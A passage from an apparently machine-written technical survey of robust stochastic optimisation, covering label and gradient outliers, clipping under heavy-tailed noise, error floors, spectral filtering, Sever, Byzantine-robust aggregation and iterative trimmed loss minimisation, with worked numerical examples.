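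The same algorithm handles Cauchy noise, because Suggala and colleagues treat the extreme part of the noise as outliers. The error is then almost the same as for Gaussian noise of the same scale. They assume that the corruption is independent of both the inputs and the ordinary noise. They note that no method can guarantee an error below the order of εσ against an adversary who sees the data first.

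Later work extends these results beyond ordinary regression. *Consistent Estimation for PCA and Sparse Regression with Oblivious Outliers* (d'Orsi, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proves consistency for regressions in which only a few inputs matter and for recovering a low-rank matrix from corrupted entries. *Robust Sparse Regression with Non-Isotropic Designs* (Liu and Novikov, 2024) allows one adversary to corrupt most of the labels without regard to the inputs while another rewrites a small share of the examples after seeing them.

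### Massart noise and exact inliers

SGD-exp, the algorithm of Jeong and colleagues, reaches w⋆ under Massart noise at any corruption probability ε below one half, even though the corrupter may look at the input. This is possible because their theorem assumes that every uncorrupted label is exact. In the example with x = ±1, the absolute loss gave an error of 0.14σ, which is zero when the labels are exact because σ is then zero.

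SGD-exp is SGD on the absolute loss with a step size that shrinks by a constant factor at every step. Suppose the current parameters are wrong. Along the direction of the input, an exact label always pushes them the right way, and in the worst case a corrupted label pushes them equally hard the wrong way. Because chance decides which labels the corrupter may change, the average push towards w⋆ is proportional to

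(1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε.

If the errors are instead symmetric and independent of the input, a corrupted label pushes the wrong way at most half the time. The average push is then proportional to at least (1 − ε/2) − ε/2 = 1 − ε, which is positive for any ε below 1.

After T examples, the error is at most of order exp(−cT(1 − 2ε)²/(d log²T)) for some constant c, ignoring a less important prefactor. Under symmetric independent noise, 1 − ε replaces 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.4, (1 − 2ε)² is 0.04 and (1 − ε)² is 0.36, so the exponent is nine times larger under the milder noise. In simulations by Jeong and colleagues with 50 parameters, the error kept shrinking exponentially with up to 90% of labels corrupted by symmetric noise, or up to 47.5% by sign reversals. Under Massart noise, no algorithm can tolerate a corruption rate above one half, because if half the labels have their signs reversed at random,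 data generated by w⋆ look exactly like data generated by −w⋆.

*Quantile Randomized Kaczmarz for Streaming Linear Systems with Massart Noise* (2026) analyses a different algorithm under both kinds of noise. Its bounds generally allow more corruption when the errors are independent of the inputs.

The calculation of the average push no longer holds if the corrupter can also choose which labels to change. Examples with larger inputs in a given direction push harder in that direction. When inputs are normally distributed, the 24% of examples with the largest inputs in a direction supply half of the total push, so corrupting them is enough to cancel the push from all the others. Jeong and colleagues leave open how much corruption SGD-exp can tolerate from such a corrupter.

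### Noise added to the gradient

*First Order Stochastic Optimization with Oblivious Noise* (Diakonikolas, Park and colleagues, 2024) adds the errors to the gradient rather than to the labels, where all the regression results have them. Each time the algorithm queries the gradient at w, it receives the clean gradient plus ordinary noise of variance at most σ² and an extra error ξ. The distribution of ξ does not depend on w. The error is zero with probability at least α and otherwise unrestricted, so it need not have a mean.

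If α is one half or less, no algorithm is guaranteed to find the right answer. Diakonikolas and colleagues show this with the clean loss w², whose gradient is 2w, and errors that are −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability. The first two rows of the table are their example, and the third follows the same pattern.

| Clean loss | Clean gradient | Equally likely errors | Gradients received | Minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
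| w² | 2w | −2, 0, 2 | 2w − 2, 2w, 2w + 2 | 0 |
| (w − 1)² | 2w − 2 | 0, 2, 4 | 2w − 2, 2w, 2w + 2 | 1 |
| (w + 1)² | 2w + 2 | −4, −2, 0 | 2w − 2, 2w, 2w + 2 | −1 |

The algorithm receives gradients from the same distribution at every w in all three cases, so no number of samples can identify the clean loss. The same problem arises with two equally likely errors, when exactly half the gradients are outliers. For example, the loss w² with errors of 0 and 2 produces the same gradients as (w + 1)² with errors of −2 and 0.

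This problem doesn't arise in regression with mostly wrong labels, because each label error is multiplied by the input x or its sign before it enters the gradient, and the inputs' random signs make the errors cancel. Errors added directly to the gradient aren't multiplied by these random signs, so nothing makes them cancel.

Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore let their algorithm return a short list of candidates, at least one of which must be good. It first estimates a list of possible clean gradients at one point, which in the example are −2, 0 and 2 at w = 0. Estimating a new list at every step would make the number of possible paths grow exponentially, but this is unnecessary because the errors are independent. Their distribution is the same everywhere, so moving from one point to another shifts the whole distribution of received gradients by the change in the clean gradient. At w =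 5 the received gradients are 8, 10 and 12, so the algorithm adds the shift of 10 to every candidate.

Without ordinary noise, the median of the differences between gradients received at the two points equals the shift, because the difference between two independent errors is symmetric around zero. Ordinary noise makes the median less accurate, so the algorithm uses it as a first estimate and refines it. The algorithm then runs gradient descent once for each candidate. In the example, the three runs end at 1, 0 and −1.

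For smooth losses, at least one point on the final list has a clean gradient whose norm is at most a constant times ησ, plus an optimisation error that the user can choose. Here η is an accuracy setting between 0 and 1, not the step size. A smaller η gives greater accuracy, but the number of gradients needed and the length of the list both grow exponentially in 1/η. If outliers are a sufficiently small minority, the list contains a single point. If the loss has plateaus or several valleys, even a point that meets the gradient bound may be a stationary point rather than the clean optimum.

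A reactive adversary violates the assumption that the errors do not depend on w. If the error distribution can change from one point to the next, we can no longer infer the change in the clean gradient from the shift in the received gradients.

### Clipping under heavy tails

Heavy-tailed gradient noise is milder than the outliers Diakonikolas and colleagues allow, because it averages to zero, though its variance may be infinite. Theorists usually assume that, for some p between 1 and 2, the pth power of the noise's length is at most σᵖ on average. When p = 2, this is the ordinary assumption of finite variance.

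The standard remedy is gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a threshold τ to length τ and keeps its direction. Clipping reduces variance but introduces bias, because the shortened gradients on one side may no longer balance those on the other. Near the optimum, where the clean gradient is close to zero, the bias is at most about σᵖ/τᵖ⁻¹ and the variance at most about σᵖτ²⁻ᵖ. Averaging over T steps divides the variance by T. If the threshold is τ = σT¹ᐟᵖ, both the bias and the remaining noise are of order σ/Tʳ, with r = 1 − 1/p. The threshold therefore rises with the length of the run, and both errors approach zero as T grows.

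*On the Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped Gradient Methods* (Liu, 2026) proves matching rates for the final parameters, which people use in practice, rather than for an average over the run. With high probability, the excess loss shrinks like T⁻ʳ for convex losses and T⁻²ʳ for strongly convex ones. For losses with bounded slopes, known lower bounds show that no algorithm can improve on these rates. The only earlier high-probability result for the final parameters covered smooth convex losses and had a rate of about T to the power −2r/3. The table shows what the new rates imply for a tenfold reduction in excess loss when T is large.

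| p | Increase in steps, convex loss | Increase in steps, strongly convex loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times | 10 times |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 32 times |
| 1.2 | 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times |

Clipping also makes bad runs rarer. A bound for plain SGD under heavy tails must grow as a power of 1/δ to hold with probability 1 − δ, whereas Liu's bounds with clipping grow only as a power of log(1/δ). Reducing the chance of failure from 1% to 0.01% multiplies 1/δ by 100 but only doubles log(1/δ).

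*Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (2026) traces this line of work to a 2020 proof that clipped SGD converges on average for non-convex losses. According to *Convergence Analysis of Randomized Subspace Normalized SGD under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026), many later analyses require a carefully tuned threshold and knowledge of quantities such as the size of the noise. Liu's threshold also depends on the noise level and the length of the run.

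Normalised SGD avoids the threshold by dividing each gradient by its length, keeping only the direction. With one parameter and one example per step, only the gradient's sign remains, so training settles where positive and negative signs are equally common. At that point the median gradient is zero rather than the mean, and the two differ under skewed noise. Averaging gradients before normalising them reduces the discrepancy. *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* (2026) reports that Liu and Zhou reached an optimal rate without clipping in 2025 by combining normalisation with batches and momentum, a running average of past gradients. It also notes that researchers still disagree about how heavy the tails of gradient noise in neural networks are.

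These clipping rates all depend on the unclipped noise averaging to zero. If someone places ten of the toy problem's 100 points at +1,000, clipped gradient descent settles at w = τ/9, where the pull of w from each of the 90 inliers balances the pull of τ from each of the ten outliers. A threshold of 1 gives an error of 0.11, and a threshold of 90 gives an error of 10. Raising the threshold with the length of the run removes the error floor under heavy tails, but it increases the error from these outliers.

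## What can be proved when outliers may be anything?

If outliers can take any value, no algorithm can eliminate all error, however large the dataset, because two clean distributions with different means can produce exactly the same data once an adversary has added outliers.

### One dataset, two explanations

Suppose that 90% of the numbers in a very large dataset are 0 and 10% are 3.16. The clean data may all be 0, with the rest supplied by an adversary, or the whole dataset may be clean. The clean mean is 0 in the first case and 0.316 in the second. An algorithm receives the same data in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which is off by at least 0.158 in one of them. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

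*Sparse Mean Estimation in Adversarial Settings via Incremental Learning* (2023) uses this construction for any outlier fraction ε, with the unusual numbers at σ/√ε. The clean data then have variance at most σ² under either explanation, and the two means differ by σ√ε. So if we know only that the clean data have variance at most σ², the error floor is at least of order σ√ε.

The same trick works for many other pairs of distributions. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) shows that under Huber contamination, an adversary can make P₁ and P₂ indistinguishable if their total variation distance is ε/(1 − ε). The proof uses the curve that follows the larger of the two densities at every point. The area under this curve is 1 + ε/(1 − ε) = 1/(1 − ε), so multiplying the curve by 1 − ε gives a probability density. This density is everywhere at least 1 − ε times either original density, so the adversary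 can produce it from P₁ or P₂ by adding outliers that make up a fraction ε of the data.

An adversary who can also remove clean examples can make two distributions indistinguishable when they are about twice as far apart. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (Chen, Sridharan and Steurer, 2024) explains that the adversary turns both distributions into their average, ½(P₁ + P₂), which is within ε of each if they are within 2ε of each other.

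For two bell curves with standard deviation σ, the total variation distance is about 0.4 times the gap between the means, measured in units of σ. The adversary can therefore hide only a gap of order εσ, which is much smaller than σ√ε when ε is small. Bell curves have so few extreme values that the adversary can't pass off extreme outliers as clean data. Under Huber contamination with ε = 0.1, no method can guarantee an error below 0.14σ. Distant outliers move the median by exactly this amount, so the median has the best possible guarantee.

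The table gives floors under strong contamination, in units of σ. The last column is based on two clean distributions, each with variance σ². One has a fraction 2ε of its values far to the left, and the other has the same fraction far to the right.

| Outlier fraction | Clean data follow a bell curve | Clean data have variance at most σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0025 | 0.045 |
| 1% | 0.025 | 0.14 |
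| 10% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 49% | 2.3 | 7.0 |

Near one half, outliers also use up the data. Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, prove that for bell-curve data in d dimensions, the best possible squared error is of order

σ²d / (n(1 − 2ε)) + σ²ε² log(e/(1 − 2ε)).

The first term is the usual sampling error, but with n(1 − 2ε) examples instead of n, because the adversary can use each outlier to cancel a clean example. If 4,900 of 10,000 examples are outliers, the sampling error is about what 200 clean examples would give. The second term is the floor, which more data does not reduce.

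All these floors depend on σ, so a proof still needs an assumption about the inliers. Diakonikolas and Kane describe clean distributions in which a share ε of the examples equal the mean and no other value repeats. Without outliers, finding the mean is trivial because it is the only value that repeats. An adversary who moves those examples erases all information about the mean.

The floors carry over to training. With the loss ½(w − y)², the clean optimum is the clean mean, so the table applies directly to w. For other losses, let σ be the largest standard deviation of the clean gradients in any direction. Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization* that if the parameters lie in a region of diameter D, no algorithm can guarantee an excess loss below the order of Dσ√ε for every convex problem.

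### Descent with approximate gradients

Training can reach floors of this order if each step uses a good enough estimate of the clean gradient. Suppose that the clean loss F is μ-strongly convex and L-smooth, and that every vector gₜ used in training satisfies

‖gₜ − ∇F(wₜ)‖ ≤ α.

The University of Washington lecture calls these α-approximate gradients. With a step size η of at most 1/L, the earlier argument for biased gradients, with α as the bias and no noise, bounds the distance Dₜ from the clean optimum:

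Dₜ ≤ (1 − ημ)ᵗD₀ + α/μ.

The errors may arise in any way, and an adversary may coordinate them from one step to the next, as long as each is at most α.

Without convexity, a weaker result holds. A step of size 1/L lowers the clean loss by at least (‖∇F(wₜ)‖² − α²)/(2L), so the loss keeps falling while the clean gradient is longer than α. Training eventually reaches a point where the clean gradient is about α or shorter, though that point may be on a plateau.

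A robust estimate of the mean gradient can serve as gₜ, as in the method of Prasad and colleagues. If the estimator's error is at most Cσ√ε for some constant C, training ends within Cσ√ε/μ of the clean optimum.

After the first step, wₜ depends on the data, including the outliers, so the clean gradients at wₜ are no longer a fresh random sample. According to the lecture, a proof must either use new data at every step or show that the clean gradients behave well at every w the algorithm might visit.

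### How outliers hide in many dimensions

For a single parameter, the median is a good enough estimator. Models have many parameters, and there the obvious methods fail.

Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters and each clean gradient is ∇F plus independent noise with standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. Near the optimum, nearly every clean gradient has a length of about √10,000 = 100. An adversary replaces a tenth of the gradients with vectors of length 100 that all point the same way. These vectors are about as long as the inliers, so a test of length can't find them, but they shift the average by about 10.

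Clipping doesn't help either. In the toy problem, a lower threshold reduced the error because the inliers' gradients had no noise. Here, a threshold τ below 100 shortens the inliers' gradients as well as the outliers'. The outliers pull with a total force of 0.1τ. The inliers' noise still cancels, but clipping multiplies the useful part of their gradients by about τ/100, so their total force is only 0.9 × (τ/100) × ‖∇F‖. The two forces balance when ‖∇F‖ is about 11, for any τ below 100. In general, training stalls at a clean gradient of about σε√d/(1 − ε), where d is the number of parameters.

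The coordinate-wise median also fails, because outliers can move the median of each coordinate by about 0.14, and errors of that size in 10,000 coordinates form an error vector of length 14. Diakonikolas and Kane note that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, can also have an error of order ε√d.

### Spectral filtering

Spectral filtering avoids the factor √d by looking for outliers that shift the average in the same direction. Suppose the outliers shift the average by δ in some direction. Since they make up only a share ε of the data, they must lie about δ/ε from the clean mean in that direction on average. This adds at least about ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. If the variance is at most a constant times σ² in every direction, δ is at most of order σ√ε, which matches the lower bound.

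A large shift thus always leaves a visible trace. In the example with 10,000 parameters, the variance is about 901 in the outliers' direction and about 1 in every other. The filter works as follows:

1. Average the gradients and subtract the average from each.
2. Find the direction v in which the centred gradients have the largest variance.
3. Give each example a score, the square of its centred gradient's component along v.
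4. If the average score is at most a fixed multiple of σ², stop and return the average gradient.
5. Otherwise, draw a threshold at random between 0 and the highest score, remove every example that scores above it or equals it, and go back to the first step.

The random threshold removes each example with a probability proportional to its score. When the variance is far too large, the outliers account for most of the total score, so on average the filter removes more outliers than inliers. In the example, the average lies 10 from the clean mean along v. Outliers score about 90² = 8,100 and inliers about 100, so an inlier has only about a 1% chance of being removed in the round that removes the outliers.

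Some outliers may remain, but this is harmless. Outliers that point in random directions largely cancel out, and may be indistinguishable from inliers anyway. Diakonikolas and Kane therefore aim to remove only the outliers that significantly affect the average.

When ε is small enough, filtering achieves an error of order σ√ε in any dimension, using about d/ε examples, ignoring logarithms. When ε is close to one half, Chen and colleagues report that the best earlier filter guarantees an error of order σ√ε/(1 − 2ε), while the lowest achievable error is of order σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε)). At ε = 0.49, these are 35σ and 5σ, ignoring constant factors. They achieve the lower order with sum-of-squares programming, which runs in polynomial time but solves a much larger optimisation problem.

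### Sever and its successors

Running a filter at every step of training takes a lot of computation. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) proposed running it only after training has finished. The algorithm, also called Sever, fits a model in the ordinary way, computes each example's gradient at the fitted parameters, filters the examples and fits again. It repeats this until the filter finds nothing to remove.

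This works because the average gradient over the remaining examples is zero at a fitted model. When the filter stops, that average is within order σ√ε of the clean gradient, so the clean gradient is at most of order σ√ε. If ordinary training leaves an average gradient of up to γ, the theorem guarantees a clean gradient of at most γ plus a constant times σ√ε, with probability at least 9/10. For a μ-strongly convex clean loss, the excess loss is then at most of order (εσ² + γ²)/μ.

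The theorem assumes that a single set of at least (1 − ε)n examples meets two conditions at every possible w. Their gradients must have variance at most σ² in every direction, and the average of those gradients must be within order σ√ε of the clean gradient. The set cannot change with w, because Sever permanently deletes examples between fits.

Diakonikolas and colleagues added outliers to two real datasets and compared Sever with simpler defences, such as removing the examples with the largest losses or the largest gradients. One dataset had 4,137 training emails, each with 5,116 features, for a spam classifier. The other had 3,084 training compounds for a drug-design regression.

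| Dataset | Outliers | Error without outliers | Sever | Simpler defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1% | 3% | 7.3% | 13.4–20.5% |
| Drug design (mean squared error) | 10% | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51–2.33 |

On the regression tasks, most of the simpler defences did worse than no defence because they mainly deleted good examples. With 3% outliers in the spam data, Sever's error reached 13.5%. Some outliers were classified correctly at first, so they had zero gradients and low scores, and they harmed the model only after the filter had removed others. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4%.

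The experiments only partly support the theorem. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested a version of Sever that removes a fixed share of examples in each of a fixed number of rounds, without the random threshold or the stopping rule. The attacks only added examples, although the theorem also covers removal. The models were linear, while the theorem also covers non-convex losses, though for those it guarantees only a small clean gradient.

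Sever also needs a great deal of data. Gao and colleagues correct an error in the original analysis and put the requirement at about

dL²/(εσ²) + dL⁴/σ⁴

examples, where L here is the largest possible distance between one example's gradient and the clean gradient. If the gradient noise has standard deviation σ in each of 1,000 directions, L is at least about 32σ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula then asks for a billion examples. If the noise is unbounded, as with bell-curve inputs, L is infinite and the guarantee is empty.

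Gao and colleagues need only about d/ε examples, or 10,000 here with ε = 0.1. They also drop the bound on individual gradients and require smoothness only of the clean loss. Their algorithm again estimates the gradient at every step, but only at points on a fine grid. To step from w, it rounds w to the nearest grid point and runs the filter there. Because the clean loss is smooth, its gradient at the grid point is almost the same as at w.

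The grid points are fixed in advance, which solves the problem that w depends on the data. The proof has to cover all of them at once. Their number grows exponentially with d, but only its logarithm affects the number of examples needed. The algorithm doesn't have to list the points, since rounding takes only about d operations. The excess loss is of order Dσ(√ε + √(d/n)), up to logarithms, which matches the paper's lower bound.

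Other papers use filtering inside different algorithms. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) runs it inside online convex optimisation to learn classifiers efficiently under nasty noise. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) addresses both outliers in the training data and a change in the data after training. For example, a house-price model might learn from partly falsified sales and then have to predict next year's prices.

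Li and colleagues seek the parameters with the lowest worst-case loss over all distributions within a given distance of the clean one. Distance is how far, on average, examples would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For linear models with convex losses of bounded slope, their algorithm comes within order √ε of the best worst-case loss, again with about d/ε examples. In their model, outliers affect only training and the distribution shift affects only later use. If there is no shift, the problem reduces to ordinary training with outliers.

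### Byzantine workers

When up to b of m machines may send any vector, the server can't simply average what it receives, so it uses a robust aggregation rule. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) lists the main such rules.

| Rule | What the server uses as the gradient |
|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | The median of each coordinate |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | The average of each coordinate without its b highest and b lowest values |
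| Geometric median | The point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors |
| Krum | The vector that lies closest to its nearest neighbours |
| Centred clipping | A reference point plus the average of the clipped differences from it |

As with outliers in a dataset, no rule works once half the machines are bad. When fewer than half are bad, a number κ describes how good a rule is. Let S² be the average squared distance of the honest vectors from their mean. A rule has coefficient κ if the squared distance between its output and that mean never exceeds κS².

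The indistinguishability argument gives a lower bound on κ. Suppose that 90 machines send 0, ten send 10, and at most ten are bad. If the ten that sent 10 are bad, the honest machines all agree, so S² is zero and the rule must return exactly 0. But the bad machines might instead be ten of those that sent 0. The honest mean is then 1.11 and S² is 9.88. The rule still returns 0, so its squared error is 1.23, an eighth of S², and κ must be at least 1/8. In general, the same calculation gives a lower bound of b/(m − 2b), which grows without limit as b approaches m/2.

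*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) compares the guarantees for several rules. With ten bad machines out of 100, κ is about 0.29 for a form of centred clipping and about 5 for the geometric median. The guarantees for Krum and the geometric median don't fall to zero even when there are no bad machines, because neither rule returns the plain average. None of these coefficients contains the dimension, but S² sums the differences over all coordinates, so a factor of √d can still enter through S.

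Honest machines often have different data. Ten hospitals training a shared model, for example, may treat different kinds of patients. Their gradients then differ even at the clean optimum, and the server can't tell an unusual hospital from a hacked one. To measure this, Gaucher and colleagues assume that

S² ≤ G² + B²‖∇F(w)‖²,

where F is the average loss of the honest machines. G limits the differences that remain at the optimum, and B limits those that grow with the gradient. Putting this into the theorem on approximate gradients gives a floor on the excess loss of

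κG² / (μ(1 − κB²)),

as long as κB² is below 1. The best rules match the lower bound for any algorithm up to a constant when the share of bad machines is small enough. The lower bound also shows that differences between honest machines reduce the number of bad ones that training can survive. The limit on their share is 1/(2 + B²), which is one half if B is zero but only a quarter if B² is 2.

Noise in the honest gradients creates a second error floor, because bad gradients that fall within the noise's spread can also go undetected. Smaller steps remove the error from ordinary gradient noise but not this floor, since the bad machines can push the same way every time. Ruan and colleagues prove that momentum does remove it. Each honest machine sends a running average of its recent gradients, so its noise cancels over time and bad gradients have a narrower range in which to go undetected. The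 differences between hospitals don't cancel, and Ruan and colleagues prove that the floor they cause is unavoidable for this kind of algorithm, with or without momentum. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) finds the same pattern for Muon, an optimiser that reshapes the momentum before each step. Its error bound includes a term for differences between machines that doesn't shrink with the step size or the momentum setting.

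If all honest machines draw from the same distribution, the error need not have a permanent floor. In *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018), the server keeps a running total of what each machine has sent. Honest totals stay close together because their noise cancels, so the server eventually detects and excludes a machine that keeps pushing in a harmful direction. A machine that stays close enough to the others to avoid exclusion can do little harm.

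For a smooth convex loss, let α now be the share of bad machines and V the largest possible error in an honest gradient. After T steps, the excess loss is at most of order

LD²/T + DV/√(mT) + αDV/√T,

up to logarithms. All three terms go to zero. An adversary who corrupts a share of every machine's data could prevent this, but here most machines send only clean gradients, and the server can learn which ones to trust. The last term doesn't contain m, and Alistarh and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid it. With a tenth of the machines bad, it equals the second term at 100 machines, and adding more machines beyond that brings little further improvement.

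## How do one algorithm's guarantees change with the outlier model?

Most of the theorems so far pair an outlier model with an algorithm designed for it, so it is hard to tell how much of a guarantee comes from the outlier model and how much from the algorithm. A few algorithms have guarantees under two outlier models, and comparing those guarantees isolates the effect of the outlier model.

### Refitting on the lowest losses

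When some labels are wrong, a model in training usually fits the correct ones first. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, observed this in image classifiers and image generators and based an algorithm on it, iterative trimmed loss minimisation. The algorithm fits a model to all the data, keeps a fixed share of the examples, those with the lowest losses, and refits the model to them. It then repeats the selection and refitting, so an example discarded in one round can return in the next. The user chooses the share to keep, which must be smaller than the share of inliers.

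Their main theorem covers linear regression with correct inputs and some wrong labels. Let Dₜ be the distance from the clean optimum after t rounds, and σ the standard deviation of the ordinary noise in the labels. Then, with high probability,

Dₜ₊₁ ≤ κₜDₜ + c√κₜ σ + (a term that vanishes as the data grow),

where c is a constant and κₜ depends on the outlier model. If the wrong labels can be anything, κₜ is at most ½, provided that the share of inliers exceeds a threshold that the theorem leaves unspecified. If the wrong labels are random numbers drawn without regard to the inputs, κₜ is at most a constant times √(Dₜ² + σ²), or a constant times (log n)/n if that is larger.

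Suppose there is no ordinary noise, the constant is 1 and the starting error is 0.1. For arbitrary wrong labels, the theorem guarantees an error of 0.05 after one round and 0.025 after two. For random wrong labels, it guarantees 0.01 and then 0.0001.

The bounds differ because κₜ is proportional to the number of outliers among the kept examples. Since the algorithm keeps fewer examples than there are inliers, for every outlier it keeps, it drops an inlier with an equal or higher loss. Without ordinary noise, the model's error on an inlier is at most proportional to Dₜ, and so is its error on a kept outlier. A kept outlier therefore affects the next fit less as the fit improves. If an adversary chose the labels, the proof allows for many outliers being kept in every round, so it guarantees only that the error shrinks by a constant factor each time. A random label is kept only if it lies close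 to the model's prediction. When the inliers' errors shrink from 0.1 to 0.01, about a tenth as many random labels are kept, so the error roughly squares in each round instead of halving.

### Why trimming leaves an error floor

When the labels contain ordinary noise, the term c√κₜ σ remains no matter how much data there is. If the wrong labels are arbitrary, this term gives an error floor of order σ. If they are random, κₜ falls to the order of σ near the clean optimum, so the floor drops to order σ³ᐟ². Reducing the noise tenfold lowers the floor by a factor of 10 for arbitrary wrong labels and about 32 for random ones.

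The floor exists because trimming removes distant outliers but not nearby ones. Suppose the toy problem's inliers follow a bell curve around 0 with standard deviation 1, a tenth of the data are outliers that all have the same value, and each round keeps the 85% of the numbers closest to the current w. The algorithm removes outliers at +1,000 in the first round, and they do no harm in a large sample. It always keeps outliers at +1, because they lie closer to the centre than many inliers do. It discards inliers instead, more from the lower tail than the upper, and settles at about 0.21 however large the dataset is. The plain average of all the data is only 0.10.

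Random labels also leave an error in the fitted model that more data doesn't remove. In Shen and Sanghavi's model, a random label replaces the correct one, so the label's error depends on the input even though the label does not. Suppose the random labels in the house-price data follow a bell curve around the average price. For an expensive house, a random label slightly below the prediction is more likely than one slightly above it, so the random labels that remain after trimming pull the prediction down, and for a cheap house they pull it up. The fitted model therefore predicts prices that are too similar. The consistency theorems of Pesme and Flammarion and of d'Orsi and colleagues don't apply here, because they assume that an independent error is added to the correct label.

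Shen and Sanghavi confirmed the floor in simulations with 100 parameters and random wrong labels. With a noise level of σ = 1, the error stopped falling as the sample grew, while a model fitted only to the correct labels kept improving. With σ = 0.1, the two models' errors were hard to tell apart below 25,000 examples. The floor may therefore be too low to notice in a small dataset with accurate labels.

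### Other kinds of wrong examples

Wrong labels can also follow a rule of their own. For example, some of the house sales might come from another country, where prices depend differently on size and location. Shen and Sanghavi prove a separate theorem for such mixtures of linear rules. If noise is negligible, κₜ is proportional to the model's distance from the correct rule divided by its distance from the nearest wrong one. If these distances are 0.1 and 1 and the constant is again 1, κₜ is 0.1 and the next error is 0.01. The guarantee is local, so it does not apply if training starts too close to the wrong rule. The algorithm may then treat the correct sales as the outliers.

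Image classifiers show a similar difference between random and organised errors. Shen and Sanghavi mislabelled some of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. In one version, they gave each mislabelled picture a random wrong class, and in the other, they gave all the mislabelled pictures of one class the same wrong class.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Trimming | Training on correct labels only |
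|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, random | 73.6% | 88.2% | 90.7% |
| 30%, same wrong class | 73.5% | 87.1% | 90.7% |
| 50%, random | 64.7% | 82.5% | 89.3% |
| 40%, same wrong class | 62.0% | 81.0% | 90.1% |

The figures are accuracies on correctly labelled test pictures. Trimming did slightly better when half the labels were randomly wrong than when 40% were systematically wrong. The theorem doesn't cover these networks because their losses are not those of a linear model.

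Trimming can fail if the outliers have wrong inputs as well as wrong labels. TORRENT, which Bhatia, Jain and Kar published in 2015, is a trimming algorithm for linear regression. Prasad and colleagues tested it on data in which a tenth of the examples had very large random inputs and a label of 0. It did poorly, and its error grew with the number of parameters.

For example, when the model has 100 parameters whose true values are all 1, these outliers have inputs 100 times as large as the inliers'. They dominate the first fit, which sets every parameter to about 0.001. The model's typical error is then about 10 on the inliers but only 0.9 on the outliers. An algorithm that discards the examples with the highest losses therefore discards inliers, and the next fit is no better. The first theorem allows any wrong labels but requires correct inputs, so it doesn't extend to Huber contamination.

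### Screening losses at every step

Quantile-k-loss SGD, Haddock and colleagues' algorithm from the opening section, also selects examples by their losses, but at every step rather than between complete fits. Its settings are the batch size k and the fraction q of the batch it keeps. Its two theorems, one for large batches and one for batches of any size, make different assumptions about the outliers.

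The theorem for large batches depends on s, the number of outliers in the whole dataset, because they could all be in one batch. The proof requires qk > s, so that the kept examples include some inliers, and (1 − q)k > s, so that the rejected examples do too. Together, these conditions require the batch to be more than twice as large as the number of outliers. With five outliers in a million examples, the batch must contain at least 12 examples, but if a tenth of the million are outliers, the algorithm must compute more than 200,000 losses per update.

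Rejected inliers limit the harm from kept outliers, much as displaced inliers do in trimming, because a kept outlier's loss is no higher than that of any rejected inlier. The theorem assumes that every inlier's loss is zero at the clean optimum, so when w is at distance D from it, smoothness limits the inliers' losses, and therefore the kept outlier's loss, to order D². The gradient norm of a smooth, nonnegative loss is at most proportional to the square root of the loss, so the outlier's gradient norm is at most χD for some constant χ. An update on an outlier may move w in the wrong direction, but its maximum length shrinks as w approaches the clean optimum.

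Training converges if the inliers' push towards the optimum outweighs the outliers' push away from it. Let ρ = s/(qk) be the largest possible share of outliers among the kept examples, and let μ* be the smallest curvature of the average loss over any set of at least qk − s inliers. The condition is

μ* > ρχ/(1 − ρ).

If every example's loss has the same smoothness constant L, then χ is at most L√(k/(k − qk − s)). For a batch of k = 100 with q = ½, one outlier in the dataset gives ρ = 0.02 and χ = 1.43L, so μ* must exceed about 0.029L. Five outliers give ρ = 0.1 and χ = 1.49L, so μ* must exceed about 0.166L. With 18 outliers, μ* must exceed about 0.99L. Since curvature can't exceed L, the theorem doesn't cover 19 outliers, even though the batch-size rule alone would allow 49.

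The condition is much harder to meet in models with many parameters. In linear regression, each example provides curvature only along its own input. The total curvature over all d directions is at most L on average, so the weakest direction has curvature at most L/d. For the batch of 100, the condition can therefore hold with at most six parameters if there are five outliers, and at most 34 if there is one. With larger batches and q = ½, k must be at least about 2.8sd. Since the batch can't be larger than the dataset, the condition allows at most about 0.35% outliers in a regression with 100 parameters.

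Under these conditions there is no error floor. Wrong labels can take any value because they don't affect the smoothness of the squared loss. Inputs are more restricted, since an outlier with an input ten times as long as the others has a smoothness constant a hundred times as large, which makes χ ten times as large.

Exact convergence depends on all the clean losses reaching zero at the same point. If the inliers' labels are noisy, some rejected inliers have positive losses even at the clean optimum. An outlier with a slightly lower loss than theirs can then pass the filter at that optimum, and its gradient doesn't shrink to zero. The inliers' gradients also keep w moving, as in ordinary SGD.

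### Small batches

A batch of ten could consist entirely of outliers, so the second theorem replaces the counting argument with assumptions about probability and size. The chance of updating on an outlier must be at most π throughout the region that training visits, and the average squared gradient of the selected outliers must be at most G². Each step then satisfies

E[Dₜ₊₁²] ≤ κDₜ² + 2πη²G²,

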